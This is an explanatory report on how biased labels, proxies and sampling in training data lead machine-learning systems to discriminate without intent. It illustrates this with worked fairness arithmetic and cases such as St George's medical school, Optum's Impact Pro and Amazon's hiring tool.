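# How bias in training data produces discrimination without discriminatory intent

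## What does it mean to discriminate without intending to?

Discrimination without intent occurs when a practice leaves members of one social group worse off than others, even though nobody who designed or applies it wanted that result. This kind of discrimination is much older than computing. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), the technology policy researcher Solon Barocas and the lawyer Andrew Selbst told the US employment commission that much present-day inequality comes from unconscious bias, entrenched routines and the lasting economic effects of earlier discrimination, and explained how software could add to it. Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies now use systems that derive their decision rules from past records. If those records reflect unequal treatment, the rules can reproduce it.

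### How a system learns from examples

Suppose a bank must decide which loan applications to approve. It has records of 10,000 past loans, which are its training data. Each record lists what the bank knew about the borrower when it made the loan (income, debts, years in the current job) and whether the borrower repaid. The information about the borrower is called the features, and whether the borrower repaid is called the label.

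In machine learning, a program searches for the approval rule that best reproduces the labels from the features, instead of a programmer writing the rule by hand. The bank then applies that rule to a new applicant, whose label nobody knows yet, and gets a prediction, usually a score. According to the textbook chapter *Classification*, the best possible score is the share of people with the same features who repay. If 80 of every 100 people with a certain income, debt and job history repay, the best score for an applicant with those features is 0.8.

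The bank still has to choose a cut-off. If a default loses as much as a repaid loan earns, the bank should approve everyone whose probability of repaying is above 0.5. If a default loses four times as much, the bank breaks even at 0.8 and should refuse anyone below that.

This procedure doesn't require an opinion about any group, and it doesn't check whether the labels are accurate. Barocas and Selbst give the example of an employer who has rated disabled workers below colleagues who performed equally well. A system that learns from those ratings has no other evidence about the work, so it builds its rule from the low ratings as if they were accurate.

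### Three senses of "bias"

Writers use the word "bias" in at least three ways, and much confusion comes from switching between them. In *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) used software to group the abstracts of 6,520 articles by the words they share. They found 18 topics, often with different conceptions of bias. In some work on neural networks, a bias is a number that engineers adjust to make the model perform better.

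In statistics, an estimate is biased if its average differs from the true value. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, imagine that Amazon's estimated delivery times were consistently a few hours too early. This statistical bias would not necessarily hurt one group of customers more than another. According to *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), the idea that such a deviation is a fault may have begun with the statistician Ronald Fisher.

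The social sense of discrimination concerns unequal treatment or unequal results that people find objectionable. For example, Barocas and colleagues report on a 2016 investigation into where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. In many US cities, Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in a neighbourhood with the service.

In the psychological sense, a bias is a learned leaning that a person may never put into words. People can have one without knowing it, and can even be sincerely opposed to it, as *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out.

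A model can be free of statistical bias and still reproduce a social inequality. Men and women differ in average income, partly because of long-lasting social barriers, and a model that predicts income accurately for both sexes reproduces that gap. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses the term "historical bias" for data of this kind, in which a variable depends on a sensitive trait even though in principle it should not.

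Compound terms help distinguish the senses of "bias". "Label bias" uses the statistical sense and means errors in the labels that disadvantage one group more than another. "Implicit bias" uses the psychological sense and means an automatic association that can influence a person's judgement. For the social sense, this report uses "discrimination" and "unequal outcome" from here on because they are clearer than "bias".

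### Groups, individuals and intent

To discriminate can simply mean to tell cases apart, as every lending rule does. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, calls this "differentiation" and reserves "discrimination" for the objectionable or illegal kind. The distinction depends partly on history. The groups that the law protects, such as those defined by race, sex, religion or disability, have faced systematic and unjustified mistreatment. Barocas and colleagues remark that Amazon's delivery map would not have caused a similar outcry if it had favoured postcodes ending in an odd digit.

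A charge of discrimination against a group rests on comparing how often its members and other people get the loan or the job, or how often the system misjudges them, while a charge of discrimination against an individual concerns one decision. *differences that make a difference*, a chapter on profiling, describes an employer who hesitates to promote young women because more women than men leave promising careers for family reasons. An ambitious candidate who never considered leaving can fairly object to being judged by her group, even if the employer is right about the average.

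A selection process can treat individuals unfairly even when it selects people from each group at the same rate. Suppose a company hires the same share of applicants from two groups, but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other. A comparison of hiring rates would show no disparity. Yet qualified people in the second group would lose jobs to unqualified ones, and the poor performance of those hired would later count against the whole group.

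The law article *Understanding Discrimination in the Scored Society* separates explicit discrimination, implicit discrimination and disparate impact. A landlord who turns away Black tenants because they are Black discriminates on purpose. A manager who believes in equal treatment but marks down a disabled employee's work without noticing discriminates unconsciously. Amazon's delivery map is an example of a neutral rule with unequal effects. The company said it had designed the system around efficiency and cost, and that race was not an explicit factor. In segregated cities, those criteria were enough to produce the disparity. Barocas and colleagues do not know whether the system used machine learning, though a learned rule could plausibly have had the same effect. US law deals with neutral rules under disparate impact, and with deliberate or open distinctions under disparate treatment.

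A learned system most resembles the neutral rule, since software has no prejudice to conceal or overlook. But its training data may consist of decisions made by people who were prejudiced, whether or not they knew it. Any intent to discriminate therefore lies with the people who made those decisions, built the system or chose to use it. Those who made the old decisions may have meant harm even if those who built or chose the system did not.

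### Measuring who bears the errors

Approval rates alone are a crude measure of unfairness, because groups can differ in the share of members who would repay. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed checking whether people who would repay a loan are equally likely to get one in each group.

The true positive rate is the share of people who truly have the outcome whom the system identifies. In lending, that is the share of good borrowers whom the bank approves. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system wrongly flags, here the share of would-be defaulters who get a loan. The difference between two groups' true positive rates is the equal opportunity gap. In symbols:

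gap = Pr(approved | would repay, group A) − Pr(approved | would repay, group B)

Ten invented applicants are enough to show the arithmetic. Six belong to group A and four to group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 4 | 2 |
| Would repay, and approved | 3 | 1 |
| True positive rate | 75% | 50% |
| Would not repay | 2 | 2 |
| Would not repay, but approved | 1 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 50% | 0% |

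A good borrower from group B is 25 percentage points less likely to get a loan than an equally good one from group A. This difference is the equal opportunity gap. The gap in approval rates is wider, at 42 points (four of six in group A against one of four in group B), partly because the groups have different base rates, meaning how common the outcome is in each group. Two thirds of group A would repay, compared with half of group B.

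The system works better for group B, however, when judged by accuracy, the measure developers quote most often. The bank decides correctly for three of the four people in group B (75%) and four of the six in group A (67%). But accuracy doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistake. The bank's one error in group B denies a loan to someone who deserved it, while one of its two errors in group A gives a loan to someone who did not.

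With groups this small, changing a single decision would move group B's true positive rate from 50% to 100%, so a real audit needs far more people. It also has to state which outcome counts as "positive". In models of loan default, the positive outcome is often the default itself, as *Classification* warns, and false positives and false negatives then swap names. In a system that looks for benefit fraud, a false positive is an innocent person suspected of fraud, so the false positive rate matters most.

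Hardt and colleagues also defined a stricter standard, equalized odds, which adds the requirement of equal false positive rates. Both standards assume the recorded outcomes are correct. If those records are unfair to a group, a system can meet either standard and still treat the group unfairly.

### From written rules to learned ones

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) set out the first influential classification. It distinguished preexisting bias, which comes from social institutions and practices, from technical bias, which comes from technical constraints, and emergent bias, which appears only once people use a system in a particular setting. One example was a program that applied the British Nationality Act of 1981. The act recognised a man as the father only of his legitimate children but a woman as the mother of all of hers. Programmers copied this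 inequality into the software, so anyone could trace it to the statute. A rule that software derives from thousands of examples can't be traced to a given passage in this way.

Economists, lawyers and statisticians had spent about fifty years developing ways to detect discrimination in data, and *A multidisciplinary survey on discrimination analysis* (2014) records that researchers in data mining, the automated search for patterns in large datasets, had recently joined them. That same year, Barocas and Selbst examined how data mining could itself discriminate in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014, published in the *California Law Review* in 2016). They argued that such discrimination is almost always an unintended result of using the algorithm, rather than a programmer's conscious choice, and identified five places in the process where it can arise.

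Unintentional discrimination can begin with the choice of what to predict. An employer who wants "good" employees has to define "good" in measurable terms. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines a company that chooses punctuality. If people with an immigrant background tend to be poorer, live further from work and so arrive late more often, this definition puts them at a disadvantage even if they do better in every other respect.

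The labels may also record old prejudice. In the 1980s a British medical school developed a program to sort applications and used its own earlier admission decisions as the examples. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the school's selectors had.

Sampling matters because a system needs enough examples of a pattern to learn it. A firm that has hired few older people has few records of older people who excelled. If their credentials differ from those of successful younger staff, the system is unlikely to give those credentials much weight.

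The choice of features can also lead to discrimination. An employer can look up the reputation of an applicant's university for free, but it may reveal little about skill. Members of some protected groups graduate from prestigious universities at lower rates, so a rule that relies on reputation will overlook more of the capable people among them. Barocas stresses in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* that this can happen even when the decision-makers aren't prejudiced and the composition of the dataset isn't biased.

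The last of the five is the proxy, a feature or combination of features that reveals membership of a protected group. Evolv, a company that predicted staff turnover, found that the distance between home and workplace was one of its best predictors. Because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, that distance can also indicate race. Evolv stopped using it for this reason, but other companies continued to use it.

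Bad labels or thin samples produce models that are, in Barocas and Selbst's phrase, "not good enough", but a model with a proxy may be "too good". It predicts accurately because the trait the employer wants really is unevenly distributed, so better data will not remove the disparity.

Barocas and Selbst describe a sixth route, masking, in which an employer deliberately uses data mining to find a harmless-looking stand-in for race or sex and uses it to hide discrimination. Masking is intentional, so it falls outside the subject of this report. Barocas and Selbst also worried less about it than about unintentional discrimination, because employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would have little reason to pay for an elaborate disguise. Their argument is based on incentives rather than a count of cases, and the part about cost is probably weaker now that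 the tools are cheaper.

Later lists mostly cover the same sources of bias. The typology that Jarrahi and colleagues treat as standard has six types. Its "measurement bias" covers poorly chosen targets, labels and features, and its "representation bias" corresponds to sampling. It adds faults that arise when developers fit one model to groups that differ, test it on unsuitable data, or release it into conditions they did not foresee. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) returns to three broad sources (societal prejudices, human subjectivity and technical limitations), which are close to Friedman and Nissenbaum's original scheme. Diagnosis is difficult under any of these schemes. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* notes that different types of bias may have very similar effects on the data, so an auditor who finds an unequal outcome may still not know which type produced it.

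## How do flawed labels become unequal decisions?

Every training label comes from an earlier record, such as a selector's verdict, a doctor's diagnosis or a hospital bill. Label bias arises when that record is made, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) treats some mismeasurement as inevitable.

Labels can be biased for two reasons. Some record human decisions, such as whom a school invited to interview, and so reflect the prejudices of the people who decided. Others measure a convenient stand-in for what matters. A hospital's bills accurately show what it spent on a patient, but they are a poor guide to how ill the patient was if some patients get less treatment than others who are equally ill. Arrest records have both problems to some degree, because they depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.

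### A perfect score on a faulty record

Suppose a health service wants to find people who need extra care. Groups A and B each have 1,000 members, including 200 who need it. Doctors have recorded all 200 in group A but only 100 in group B, perhaps because people in group B see a doctor less often. A model trained on these records learns to predict them perfectly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
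| People who need care | 200 | 200 |
| People on record as needing care | 200 | 100 |
| People the model flags | 200 | 100 |
| Accuracy, judged by the record | 100% | 100% |
| True positive rate, judged by the record | 100% | 100% |
| True positive rate, judged by actual need | 100% | 50% |

Developers usually test a model on examples they held back from training. Here those examples come from the same records, so the test counts refusing the 100 overlooked people in group B as correct. The equal opportunity gap is therefore zero when measured against the records, but 50 percentage points when measured against actual need.

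Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't correct the error. In group B, 20% of people are in need, but doctors record that need only half the time, so the expected recorded share is 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10, whatever the sample size. Chance could move the recorded share about two percentage points in either direction with 1,000 people, but only about 0.2 points with 100,000. A larger sample therefore makes the health service more certain of 10%, when the true share is 20%.

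A small amount of independent evidence would help much more. The record lists 900 people in group B as not needing care, but 100 of them, one in nine, do need it. If the service examined 90 of the 900 at random, it would expect to find about ten people in need. It would find none if it did the same in group A.

Biased labels don't always lead to unequal decisions, however. Suppose the model uses only symptoms, and everyone who needs care has the same ones. Of the 400 people with those symptoms, doctors recorded 300 as ill, so the best score for each of the 400 is 0.75. A cut-off of 0.5 then flags all 400, whichever group they belong to. The harm appears once the model also uses a feature, such as the number of past appointments, that separates the ill people doctors recorded from those they missed.

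### St George's: learning from prejudiced selectors

St George's Hospital Medical School in London had a program that reproduced its selectors' prejudices. In the 1970s the school received 2,000 to 2,500 applications a year and rejected about three quarters of them on the written form alone. About 70% of interviewed applicants got an offer, so the first screening mattered a great deal. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the vice-dean, Geoffrey Franglen, wanted to save time and make the screening more consistent. Franglen studied how the assessors chose and wrote a program to imitate them.

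*A Blot on the Profession*, a *British Medical Journal* editorial (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), describes how Franglen adjusted the program until, by 1979, its gradings matched the selection panel's 90–95% of the time. He made by hand the kind of adjustments that learning software now makes automatically. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. An inquiry by the Commission for Racial Equality, then Britain's official body against racial discrimination, found that a non-European name could put an applicant at a 15-point disadvantage. Women were at a three-point disadvantage on average. As many as 60 applicants a year may have lost an interview because of their sex or racial origin.

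Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, gives a first-hand account of how the penalties were discovered. In November 1986 Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, found an administrator using the program and asked him to enter the same applicant twice, once as a white man and once as a non-white woman. The white man scored 19 and would have had an interview. The non-white woman scored 37, and a high score meant rejection. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties that the inquiry reported.

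The 90–95% match measured only how closely the program imitated the selectors, but the school's administrators had taken it as evidence that the program could replace them. A program that ignored names and birthplaces would have disagreed with the selectors more often and so done worse on this test. When some staff later questioned the rules on names and birthplaces, Franglen replied that they came from data on earlier admissions and would make little difference.

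Exam results were a better check, because the school's selectors had no influence over them. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) reports that 37% of the school's non-Caucasian entrants got in through clearing, the process that fills empty places once exam results are out, compared with 11% of Caucasian entrants. Many of the non-Caucasian entrants who came through clearing evidently had the grades they needed. Their late admission also hid the problem, because a count of students made St George's look unusually open. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school.

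Its selectors were not unusual. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* (McManus, Richards and colleagues, 1995) followed 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990. Applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted, even after the researchers adjusted for qualifications. A program trained on another school's decisions would probably have learned a similar penalty.

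Whether the discrimination was entirely unintended is open to dispute. The school maintained that it had not known race was in the program. Collier writes that many staff were racist and sexist, and that when a junior administrator raised the problem in 1984, a manager told him to keep it confidential. The commission criticised both the many staff who did not know what the program contained and the few who knew and did not report it. The discrimination was therefore unintentional only on the part of those who relied on the scores without asking how the program calculated them. The school accepted the findings, scrapped the program and offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

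### Spending as a stand-in for illness

In the best-known case of a stand-in label, the records were accurate. US hospitals and insurers run care management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their treatment. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million Americans a year.

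*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used medical algorithms. The paper did not name the product, but PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identified it as Impact Pro, which the health services company Optum sells. Although outside researchers rarely see the workings of a commercial system, this team had the model's inputs and scores and the patients' later medical records.

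The main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. All were insured primary care patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The model's features came from a year of insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

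The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor comparing the predictions with the labels would have found little wrong.

Obermeyer and colleagues found a different result when they compared the scores with health. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and worse anaemia than white patients with the same score. Based on earlier estimates, the difference in diabetes severity alone corresponds to a 30% difference in death rates.

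Black patients received less care than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so they cost $1,801 a year less. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, though they had more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues point to several likely causes, including transport, time off work, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients, but could not determine how much each contributes. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

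To estimate the effect on access, the team ran a simulation that swapped white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real tool could be expected to achieve this, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which can't be known in advance, and never moved a sicker white patient up from below the cut-off.

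Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" in a statement quoted in a news report in the AI Incident Database. The company argued that the cost model was only one of many things that should guide selection, and that the doctor's expertise was the most important. But the study's data included the results of doctors' decisions, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%. At this hospital, at least, doctors corrected only a small part of the disparity.

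### Changing the label

Predicting cost was reasonable. The programmes exist partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten of the most widely used tools by how well they predicted cost. In *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Ziad Obermeyer told Scientific American that cost summarises a person's health needs efficiently, appears in many datasets and needs no cleaning.

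To find out how much the choice of label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the label. They then looked at the 3% of held-out patients that each model scored highest.

| Label | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
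| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A model that predicted illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The patients it selected accounted for about a quarter less of the spending than those selected by the cost model, but about 40% more of the illness. Whether that makes it a worse model depends on the programme's purpose.

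The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million patients, and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost. They kept the same patients, features and training method, and still excluded race from the model. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

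An illness count is still a stand-in, though a closer one. It gives mild and severe conditions the same weight and includes only those a doctor has diagnosed. The sickest patients are also not necessarily those whom extra nursing would help most. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that health systems assume the two groups are the same.

Labels that record prejudiced decisions can be harder to replace. St George's, for instance, could have trained a program on how well its students later did, but it had those results only for the applicants its selectors had admitted.

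### What has changed in these tools

New York's financial and health regulators responded to the study almost immediately. On 25 October 2019, they wrote to UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company. According to Government Technology, they told the company to show that Impact Pro was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. Optum was already working with the researchers on a correction.

Change across the industry has been slower. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) drew on work with dozens of insurers, hospitals, technology companies and regulators, and concluded that biased algorithms were in use throughout the US health system. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) told a US Senate committee that many of the algorithms from the original study were still in use, but gave no number. Many developers were still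 selling predictions of cost as predictions of "health needs".

Obermeyer asked public health programmes to pay only for tools whose developers state plainly what the tools predict, and to have those predictions checked on independent data, overall and for each protected group. In the testimony, Obermeyer disclosed an interest as co-founder of a company that offers such checks for free.

Some tools may have avoided the problem while still using cost as the label. *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias* (Rode and Leida, 2020) examined two models that predict cost without using past cost as a feature and with little use of past procedures. It compared 135,247 Black members of Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people, with an equal number of white members of similar ages. Among members in the top 3% of scores from one model, white members had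 an average of 21.7 chronic conditions and Black members had 21.5. The other model also showed almost no difference.

This fits the invented example above, in which the gap disappeared when the model could not distinguish recorded patients from overlooked ones. But Milliman was testing its own product, and its researchers counted conditions from insurance claims, a method they concede misses undiagnosed illnesses. If Black members have more of these, the test could miss a real gap, just as a test against the record misses the 100 overlooked people in group B.

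### Finding an independent measure

*RISED* (2026), a framework for checking medical decision tools before use, sets three conditions for a measure of need that can expose a faulty label. The measure must not be derived from the label or from the features used to construct the label. A clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need rather than of how much care people use. It must also come from outside the data that feed the model. The framework describes checking a tool against its own training label as a common mistake, and its software warns users who try to do so.

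Under the framework, a tool's scores should also rank patients in roughly the same order as the independent measure, with a rank correlation of at least 0.70 (1 would mean identical order). If a tool passes with one measure of need and fails with another, the buyer should look for a better measure before drawing a conclusion.

Rode and Leida's count of health conditions does not meet the third condition, because it comes from the same kind of claims data as the model's features. The blood tests in the 2019 study come closer, because a high blood sugar reading doesn't depend on what the hospital spent or what a doctor thought of the patient. But the reading exists only if somebody ordered the test, and doctors do not test all groups equally. Examining a random sample of patients avoids this problem but costs more than reusing records.

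A cheaper approach is to compare the labels a hospital already has. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method based on how readily a model learns each label for each group. Using the three labels from the relabelling experiment and a race-balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, the method detected the problem with using cost as a label and identified a fairer one. But it can choose only among labels that somebody has already recorded. If all of them miss the same patients, someone still has to examine people whom the records list as healthy.

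## Why does removing race or sex from the data not prevent discrimination?

St George's did not ask applicants about race, and Impact Pro did not use race as a feature, yet both systems disadvantaged some racial groups. Computer scientists call the practice of leaving a protected trait out of a model's features "fairness through unawareness". It can work only if the remaining features reveal little about who belongs to the group, but they usually reveal a lot. Barocas and Selbst, whom Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes, use the term "redundant encodings" for other data that still carry the same information after the trait is removed.

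### How ordinary features reveal a group

Sometimes a single remaining feature reveals the attribute that was removed. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) examined a US census dataset that researchers often use to test fairness methods. Its column for family relationships has the entries "husband" and "wife", which give away a person's sex.

More often, many weak clues together indicate a person's group. Suppose a company holds 25 yes-or-no facts about each applicant. Each fact is true of 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and within each group the facts are unrelated. Guessing an applicant's group from one fact is right 60% of the time. Guessing from the majority of the 25 facts is right about 85% of the time, and with 101 facts this rises to about 98%. Deleting one of the 25 lowers the success rate by only about a percentage point. *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information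 Problem* (Cofone, 2019) argues that this is why nobody can list all the proxies in advance, and cites research that inferred traits such as sexual orientation from people's Facebook likes.

Researchers measure how much the features reveal about group membership by training a second model to predict it from them. They usually report the model's AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member of the group than to a randomly chosen non-member, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the model always ranks the member higher.

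*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* used this measure to test whether strong proxies make biased labels more harmful. The researchers changed every positive label in the disadvantaged group's training examples to negative in several datasets. They then trained models without the protected trait and tested them on unaltered records.

| Data and protected trait | AUC for predicting the trait | Equal opportunity gap, original labels | Equal opportunity gap, altered labels |
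|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.998 | 1 point | 48 points |
| Census income, sex | 0.93 | 8 points | 55 points |
| Reoffending, race | 0.69 | 17 points | 15 points |
| Census employment, race | 0.68 | 5 points | 9 points |

When the proxies were strong, the models learned to apply the false labels only to the disadvantaged group. When the proxies were weak, the models could not separate the groups well, so the false labels lowered the true positive rate of both. Real datasets are unlikely to have labels this bad, but altering just a fifth of the positive labels widened the gap in the census income data from 8 points to 21.

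AUC can miss a feature that identifies only a few members of a group, because it averages over everyone. Suppose 1% of the women who apply for a job went to a women's college. The college's name identifies those women with near certainty, but its AUC for distinguishing women from men among all applicants is only 0.505. In one of Sharma's simulations, a group made up 20% of the population but 91% of the people within one narrow range of a feature, and the AUC was only 0.52. Sharma, who works for the lending company Upstart, proposes checking each feature for the value that most raises the odds that a person belongs to the group.

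### How a cut-off can widen the original gap

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 equally qualified job applicants, who live in two segregated districts. Past employers hired 60% of group A and 30% of group B in both districts. A company trains a model on those decisions. To make the model fair, it removes group membership from the data and leaves only the district.

| | District 1 | District 2 |
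|---|---|---|
| Applicants from group A | 800 | 200 |
| Applicants from group B | 200 | 800 |
| Hired by past employers | 480 + 60 = 540 | 120 + 240 = 360 |
| Model's score for each resident | 54% | 36% |

Group A's average score is 0.8 × 54 + 0.2 × 36 = 50.4%, and group B's is 0.2 × 54 + 0.8 × 36 = 39.6%. The difference is 10.8 points, well below the 30-point gap in past hiring. Segregation enters this figure twice, since it determines both how far apart the districts' scores are and how unevenly the groups are spread between them:

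difference in average scores = 30 × (0.8 − 0.2)² = 10.8

The deletion seems to help somewhat until the company has to accept or reject each applicant. If it accepts everyone with a score above 50%, it accepts all of district 1 and nobody from district 2, which means 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The gap is then 60 percentage points, twice what it was under the prejudiced employers.

Removing the group from the data did reduce the gap somewhat. A model that had it would have scored everyone in group A at 60% and everyone in group B at 30%, and the same cut-off would have produced a gap of 100 points by accepting all of A and none of B. The gap also depends on the cut-off. With the group removed, a cut-off below 36% would accept everyone and one above 54% would accept no one, so neither would produce a gap.

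Deleting the attribute also changes who is harmed. The 200 members of group A in district 2 now lose out because of their neighbours, while the 200 members of group B in district 1 escape. Cofone calls a feature with this effect a transfer proxy, and considers it generally undesirable because it exposes people to discrimination they did not face before.

### Amazon's hiring tool

Amazon had this problem with a tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, draws on interviews with five anonymous people familiar with the project. Starting in 2014, a team in Edinburgh built 500 models for different jobs and locations. The models learned from about 50,000 terms in CVs that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

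By 2015 the company had realised that the tool was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs.

Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral towards the specific terms it had found, but Dastin's sources said this did not guarantee that the models would not discriminate in other ways. Some later accounts go further. Cofone, citing Reuters, writes that the algorithm kept inferring gender from other words after the edit, but Dastin's report describes only a risk of further discrimination, which made the repair hard to trust.

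Besides discriminating by sex, the tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The sources said recruiters had looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone, while Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The case is good evidence that a model can pick up such proxies, but it can't establish how much harm they did without figures on the size of the penalty or on anyone who lost a job.

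### Reading race from X-rays

An employer can at least read a list of words and remove some, but medical images offer no such list. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays from hospitals not used in training, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98, depending on the dataset and the racial group. Radiologists generally believe that this task is almost impossible for a human expert.

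Gichoya and colleagues tried to find out how the models were predicting patients' race from medical images. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of just 0.55, and the patients' recorded diseases with at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body shape together reached about 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the images, where bone shows up, made little difference, and in most cases one ninth of an image worked almost as well as the whole. The models could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. The researchers concluded that removing race from medical images may be impossible.

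The finding does not extend to every kind of scan. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, models that could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos were much worse at predicting race, and did not transfer well to other institutions. Any success they had with race seemed to come from other patient characteristics that differ between racial groups.

Whether a model trained to find disease uses race is also a separate question. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledged that their study had not established any new disparities. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) explain why the usual test cannot show whether a model uses race. Researchers keep a finished disease model's internal features fixed and train a new final layer to predict race from them. If this works,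 the features contain information about race, but the original final layer may have given that information no weight.

When Glocker and colleagues balanced one set of test patients by race, age and disease rates, the racial gap in how well the model identified healthy X-rays disappeared. The model still detected fluid around the lungs less often in affected Black patients (72%) than in affected white patients (78%). *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* reports more direct evidence from many versions of a model that looks for an enlarged heart, each trained to encode race to a different degree. The error rates for Black and white patients depended strongly on that encoding, which suggests that this model did use race as a shortcut.

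### When a proxy is also relevant

In the district example, an applicant's district predicts hiring only because it indicates their group. An analyst who knows each applicant's group can check this by comparing hiring rates across districts within each group. Members of group A had a 60% chance of being hired in either district, and members of group B had a 30% chance, so the district doesn't improve the prediction once the group is known. Deleting the district from the data would make the model slightly worse at matching the employers' decisions (55% correct instead of 59%) but no worse at finding qualified people.

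This check can fail because it relies on the labels. If past employers marked down graduates of women's colleges more than other women, the college's name would still predict hiring among women, and would wrongly appear to carry relevant information.

Many proxies for race or sex also carry relevant information. Cofone gives the example of education, which in some societies correlates with race but also predicts how well people do a job. Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each, and 60% of group A and 40% of group B have taken a training course. Of those who took the course, 80% can do the job, compared with 40% of the others. An employer with 1,000 vacancies can hire everyone who took the course, or ignore the course and choose at random.

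| | Hire those who took the course | Ignore the course |
|---|---|---|
| Capable people among the 1,000 hired | 800 | 600 |
| Share of capable people in group A who are hired | 75% | 50% |
| Share of capable people in group B who are hired | 57% | 50% |

Ignoring the course closes the 18-point equal opportunity gap, but the employer also hires 200 fewer capable workers. Capable people in both groups, including the group the deletion was supposed to help, have a worse chance of getting a job. An employer who deleted every feature with any link to the group could end up, as Cofone puts it, with nothing but randomness.

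The loss of accuracy from deleting a proxy is often much smaller in practice. Sharma found that education was a proxy for one racial category in Californian census data, and that deleting it from a model of people's incomes lowered the model's AUC only from 0.896 to 0.887. Other features, such as occupation, probably made up for most of the loss. But features that can replace education as a predictor of income may also replace it as a clue to race, so a deletion that barely reduces accuracy may also do little to prevent discrimination.

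Deleting proxies has had mixed results in practice. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports that deleting the strongest proxy for marital status from the census income data considerably reduced the gaps between groups. Deleting the strongest proxy for race from the employment data, where proxies were already weak, had almost no effect. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* reports on a model that sorts pathology reports by type of cancer. Removing the parts of the model's internal representation most closely linked to race did not change accuracy or fairness much, apparently because information about race was spread thinly throughout the representation.

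But making a model fairer does not always make it less accurate. In the experiment on enlarged hearts, some versions of the model treated the two racial groups more equally and still performed well.

### Why a correction needs the group

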